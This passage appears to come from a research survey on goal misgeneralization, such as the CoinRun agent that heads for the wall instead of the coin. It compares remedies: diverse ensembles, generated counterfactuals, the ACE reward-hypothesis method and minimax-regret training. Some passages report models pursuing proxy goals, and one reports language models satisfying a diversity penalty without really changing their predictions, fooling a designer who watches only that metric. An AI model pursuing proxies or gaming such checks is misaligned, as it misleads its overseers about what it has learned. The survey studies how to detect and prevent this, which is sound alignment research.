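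*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that needs no outside data for training. It makes models differ in their input gradients, which describe how a model's output would change if each part of its input changed slightly. The penalty is the dot product of two models' gradients at each training example. In the two-weight illustration, a member's gradient is its pair of weights. If two members follow the proxy, both have weights (1, 0) and the dot product is 1. If one of them follows the goal instead, with weights (0, 1), the dot product is 0. The penalty is therefore higher for a uniform ensemble than for a varied one, even though all the members give the same answers.

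Models with different input gradients at the training examples make different predictions elsewhere. Near a training example, a model's output is roughly its output on that example plus the change in the input multiplied by the gradient. Models that fit the labels all have the same output on the example, so their predictions nearby differ only because of the gradient term, and the difference grows with distance from the example.

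The researchers tested this on pictures made of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. Any one block was enough to predict the label. All 32 models, trained with different seeds, used only the handwritten digit. Adding dropout raised accuracy on the other blocks to at most 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The table gives the accuracy of the best model for each block. The upper limit comes from models trained on data in which only that block predicted the label.

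| Block | 32 ordinary models | 32 models with the penalty | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 95.6% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 81.8% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 69.2% | 77.4% |
| Photograph | 50.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

With the penalty, the models together learned all four blocks, but more of them relied on the easier ones. With eight models, the best accuracy on the photograph was 55.8%, so a small ensemble might barely represent a difficult intended feature. The block the designer wanted also can't be identified from the training pictures. Teney and colleagues leave that to a separate selection step, which needs outside information such as a few labelled test examples or an expert's inspection.

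The gradient penalty didn't always help. When Lee and colleagues implemented it for their bird pictures, it scored 33.4%, slightly below an ordinary ensemble.

### The choice of unlabelled data and network

How well D-BAT and DivDis work depends heavily on how often the shortcut gives the correct answer in the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues varied this share using pictures that combine a digit and a photograph. D-BAT worked best when the digit always indicated the wrong answer, and DivDis worked best when it indicated the right answer half the time. At other shares, the accuracy of either method fell by up to 30 percentage points. If the shortcut gives the correct answer on every unlabelled example, neither method can separate it from the intended feature.

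Both methods would probably be hard to apply to CoinRun. Even in a level with a moved coin, most screens show no coin or a coin further along the agent's path, and going right is correct on those. A designer would have to pick out screens where the goals conflict, which requires already suspecting what the proxy is.

Unlabelled data don't determine which alternative a network will learn. Benoit and colleagues prove, for example, that 199 models could label 100 test inputs so that no two models agree on more than half of them and none is right on more than half. Diversity alone therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate model, and the network also needs a bias towards alternatives that make sense.

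The network's design and earlier training mattered a great deal in the experiments. Using the second-best choice of network instead of the best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. Another test changed only the unlabelled data given to D-BAT. With one set, a simple fully connected network scored 89.2% and a ResNet 56.7%. With the other, the fully connected network scored 55.4% and the ResNet 77.0%.

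Training more models didn't make up for a poor choice of network. On the bird pictures, D-BAT's best model scored 57.1% whether the researchers trained two models or five. DivDis stayed around 50%, and in another test it got worse with as many as 64 heads. Teney and colleagues found harder features by training more models, but they used a different penalty and pictures designed to contain four equally predictive blocks.

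These scores are also optimistic because Benoit and colleagues assumed that someone would always select the best model. Designers with only a few labels might choose a worse one.

### Generated pictures and language models

If designers can't collect outside data, they might generate some. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) did this with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. They trained it on coloured shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label. If they stopped its training at the right time, it generated combinations missing from its training data, such as a familiar shape in a new colour. They then trained 100 classifiers to fit the labels and disagree about the generated pictures.

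Without a reward for disagreement, all 100 classifiers relied mainly on colour. When the researchers rewarded disagreement on generated pictures, 89% to 96% still did, depending on how they measured disagreement. Real pictures with new combinations worked only slightly better, leaving 84% to 99% of the classifiers relying on colour. A few exceptions in an ensemble of 100 can produce some disagreement, but a random group of five will often contain none.

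Yunis tried to produce diversity without outside data. One method trained a small network repeatedly on the digit-and-photograph pictures. After each round, it identified the most influential directions in the network's weights and prevented the next network from using them. The early networks used only the digit, but later ones relied increasingly on the photograph. Swapping the photograph for one from the other class eventually caused errors on more than 60% of the pictures. The later networks were also less accurate on ordinary pictures.

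The method brought almost no benefit with larger networks. Yunis trained ensembles on ImageNet and tested how useful their internal features were for classifying photographs from a different dataset. Ordinary ensembles scored 29.8%, and those trained with the blocked directions scored 30.4%. A more direct penalty, on similarity between the networks' internal representations, raised the score to 35.7%.

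The same penalty failed with language models. Yunis trained small models on simple stories and tested them on articles from Simple English Wikipedia. Ordinary ensembles had an average prediction error of 7.68, and those with the representation penalty ranged from 7.69 to 7.72. Rewarding different outputs, or giving more weight to words that earlier models got wrong, produced errors between 7.65 and 7.69. These differences are too small to count as an improvement.

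The internal representations became less similar, but the gradients of the prediction error stayed similar across the models. Yunis concludes that the models had satisfied the penalty without changing their predictions much. This resembles learner collusion, except that these models were trained one after another and differed in their internal representations instead of their outputs. A designer who monitored only the diversity measure would have thought the method was working.

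### False alarms

Forcing ensemble members to differ could cause false alarms. Lee et al. and Scimeca et al. report accuracy and diversity but not how often an alarm would sound, so the evidence on this is indirect.

Suppose the shortcut and the intended feature conflict on only 10% of the unlabelled inputs, and the two answers are equally common. If one head follows each feature, the heads disagree on exactly that 10%, which is ideal for an alarm. But the mutual information between their answers is still 0.368 nats. DivDis can reduce it to zero only if the heads disagree on half of the inputs, and the additional disagreement would not come from a conflict between the two features. D-BAT's penalty favours even more disagreement, on every outside input.

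The training labels limit this, since both heads still have to agree on labelled examples and probably on inputs that closely resemble them, but that protection can fail. In experiments by Scimeca and colleagues, the classifiers' average accuracy on ordinary pictures of coloured shapes was 100% without a reward for disagreement. Rewarding disagreement on real outside pictures reduced it to between 73% and 87%, and rewarding it on generated pictures reduced it to between 76% and 92%. If one classifier gets every ordinary picture right and another gets 80% right, they disagree on 20% of them. A designer could raise the alarm's threshold to ignore such cases, but might then miss real conflicts.

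Even a well-trained pair of heads would disagree about a moved coin when the head in control is heading for the coin. Whether that is a false alarm depends on what the designer already knows. Before anyone has settled which goal is right, the disagreement is useful because it identifies a case to ask about. After DivDis has used a few labels to choose a head, it discards the others, so no disagreement remains to raise an alarm.

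The best test would compare how often ensemble members disagree on ordinary levels, on levels that look new but where both goals call for the same behavior, and on levels where the goals conflict. An ensemble that disagrees roughly as often on the second kind as on the third has probably learned to disagree on anything new.

### Two reward hypotheses in CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied deliberate diversity to the moved-coin problem. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), produces different hypotheses about what earns the reward, rather than different policies. ACE is proprietary to the company Aligned AI, which was testing its own product. The paper describes the algorithm's inputs and outputs but not how it forms the hypotheses, so other researchers can't check that step.

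The agent first trained on ordinary levels, where the researchers recorded which situations earned a reward. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly to the right, and saved images from the first 50 time steps without receiving any reward. ACE compared these images with the recorded situations and produced two hypotheses, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end of the level and the other to getting the coin.

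The researchers used the hypotheses in two ways. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two estimated rewards. For a second agent, a person looked at one typical image for each hypothesis and chose the coin. That agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of the reward.

The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins. For comparison, they included a simple baseline that always moves or jumps to the right.

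| Agent | Levels where it got the coin | Lead over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Move-right baseline | 55.5% | |
| Standard agent | 59.1% | 3.6 points |
| Average of two reward hypotheses | 65.4% | 9.9 points |
| Coin hypothesis, after one human choice | 71.7% | 16.2 points |

The baseline shows how often an agent gets the coin just because it is on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the standard agent's small lead over this baseline may come from avoiding monsters and lava. The human choice made a much larger difference. The extra training was only 0.05% as long as the original, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the gain. In one example, the standard agent leaves the coin behind and keeps jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent turns back to get the coin.

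The prudent agent is perhaps the more interesting result for designing an alarm, because it improved without being told which goal was right. Picking up the coin on the way to the end satisfies both reward hypotheses and usually takes little extra effort. Disagreement between the hypotheses could also serve as a warning, since they would assign different values to reaching a coin in the middle of a level, but the paper doesn't test this.

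The ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, so the claim of "solving" goal misgeneralization in the paper's full title seems too strong. The paper gives one score per agent and doesn't show how much the scores would vary across repeated training runs. The researchers also scored the agents differently from Langosco and colleagues, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

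The 50 unlabelled levels helped ACE a good deal. They contained no rewards, but they showed coins away from the wall, which the ordinary training levels do not.

### Training levels that separate the goals

Designers who can create levels with moved coins can also train agents on them with the real reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. Random placement in just 2% of the levels made the agents much better at pursuing the coin at test time, and larger shares helped more.

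In the two-weight illustration, a single conflict example is enough to determine both weights. The ordinary examples require w_p + w_g = 1. The conflict input (1, −1), whose correct output is −1, requires w_p − w_g = −1. The only solution is w_p = 0 and w_g = 1, so every ensemble member that fits the data must follow the goal, whatever its prior or random seed.

Real training doesn't fit every example perfectly, so rare examples may have little influence. Langosco and colleagues saw this with agents trained in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. They gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear during training. The agents improved, but they kept using location as a proxy until the area was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

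*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that ordinary training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly if levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal are no more common than the margin of error in training. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in all but one of every 1,000 training mazes. A policy that always goes to the corner, earning the full return in the ordinary mazes and nothing in the others, still earns 99.9% of the best possible average return. Training that stops within 0.1% of the best return may therefore leave the agent with the wrong goal. The theorem does not show how often this happens.

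Minimax-regret training tries to minimize a policy's regret on levels that an adversary chooses to maximize it. Regret is the difference between the return the best policy would earn on a level and the return the current policy earns. An agent that always goes to the corner, ignoring the cheese, has no regret when the cheese is there, so the adversary chooses mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the agent has to learn to find it.

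A second theorem applies to any policy whose score against this adversary is within a small margin of the best possible. The policy's average return on any mixture of levels from the same range is then within the same margin of the best, so it can't be pursuing a proxy that does badly on those levels. Disagreement offers no such guarantee. Regret depends on the actual reward, so it exposes even an error that all the agents share.

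The theorem assumes that the reward is correct on the unusual levels, that the designer can train on them, and that the adversary is ideal. Practical versions instead keep a collection of levels and repeatedly update it with those estimated to have the highest regret. A more advanced version also makes random edits to the levels it has already found. The researchers tested both on small mazes and varied the share of levels that separated the goals.

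When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training learned the right goal only if such levels made up about 10% of training. The regret-based methods all succeeded with 1%, and some with less. In another task, where the cheese was usually on a dish and the proxy was to go to the dish, ordinary training succeeded with 1%, so the 2% that helped in CoinRun is not a general rule. The most advanced method, which edited levels and calculated the best possible return exactly, was robust in every task even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

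The method can calculate the best possible return exactly in a small maze, but in most practical tasks it has to estimate that return from what agents have achieved so far. The estimates were inaccurate in a task where agents collect keys and earn rewards for opening chests. Training levels usually had many chests and few keys, so agents learned to value keys too highly. Levels with few chests would have revealed the error, but agents rarely earned high returns there, so the method underestimated how much better they could do. With these estimates, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

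The adversary also can't choose levels it never encounters. If the training levels never separated the goals, the regret-based methods failed too, unless the random edits could create levels that did.

### What designers need in advance

The remedies differ mainly in what they require before an agent or classifier goes into use.

| Remedy | What the designer needs for training | What identifies the intended goal or feature |
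|---|---|---|
| DivDis and D-BAT | Unlabelled inputs where the features come apart | A few labels or an expert's inspection |
| Input-gradient penalty | Only the original training data | Outside information for choosing a model |
| ACE | Unlabelled levels with moved coins, and the chance to train on them | One human choice between two images |
| Random coins in training | Levels with moved coins | The correct reward on those levels |
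| Minimax-regret training | A source that at least occasionally produces levels separating the goals | The correct reward and a good estimate of the best return |

If a designer already suspects that the coin's position matters and can produce rewarded levels with the coin in other places, the simplest choice is to add some to the training data. In a training set of 100,000 levels, 2% would be 2,000 levels. In a game this takes almost no work, because a program places the coins and gives the rewards. In medicine, each additional example might need a specialist's diagnosis, and DivDis could save a lot of work because it needs only a few labels.

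Minimax-regret training makes sense when designers can generate many kinds of situations but don't know which ones matter. They don't need to describe the proxy, but their generator must be able to move the coin. If it always places the coin at the wall, they have unknowingly excluded the levels that would distinguish getting the coin from reaching the wall.

The input-gradient penalty requires the least knowledge of future inputs, but it produces a collection of models, and the designer can't tell from the training data which one to use. When no level available before deployment separates the goals, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* suggests asking a supervisor for help.
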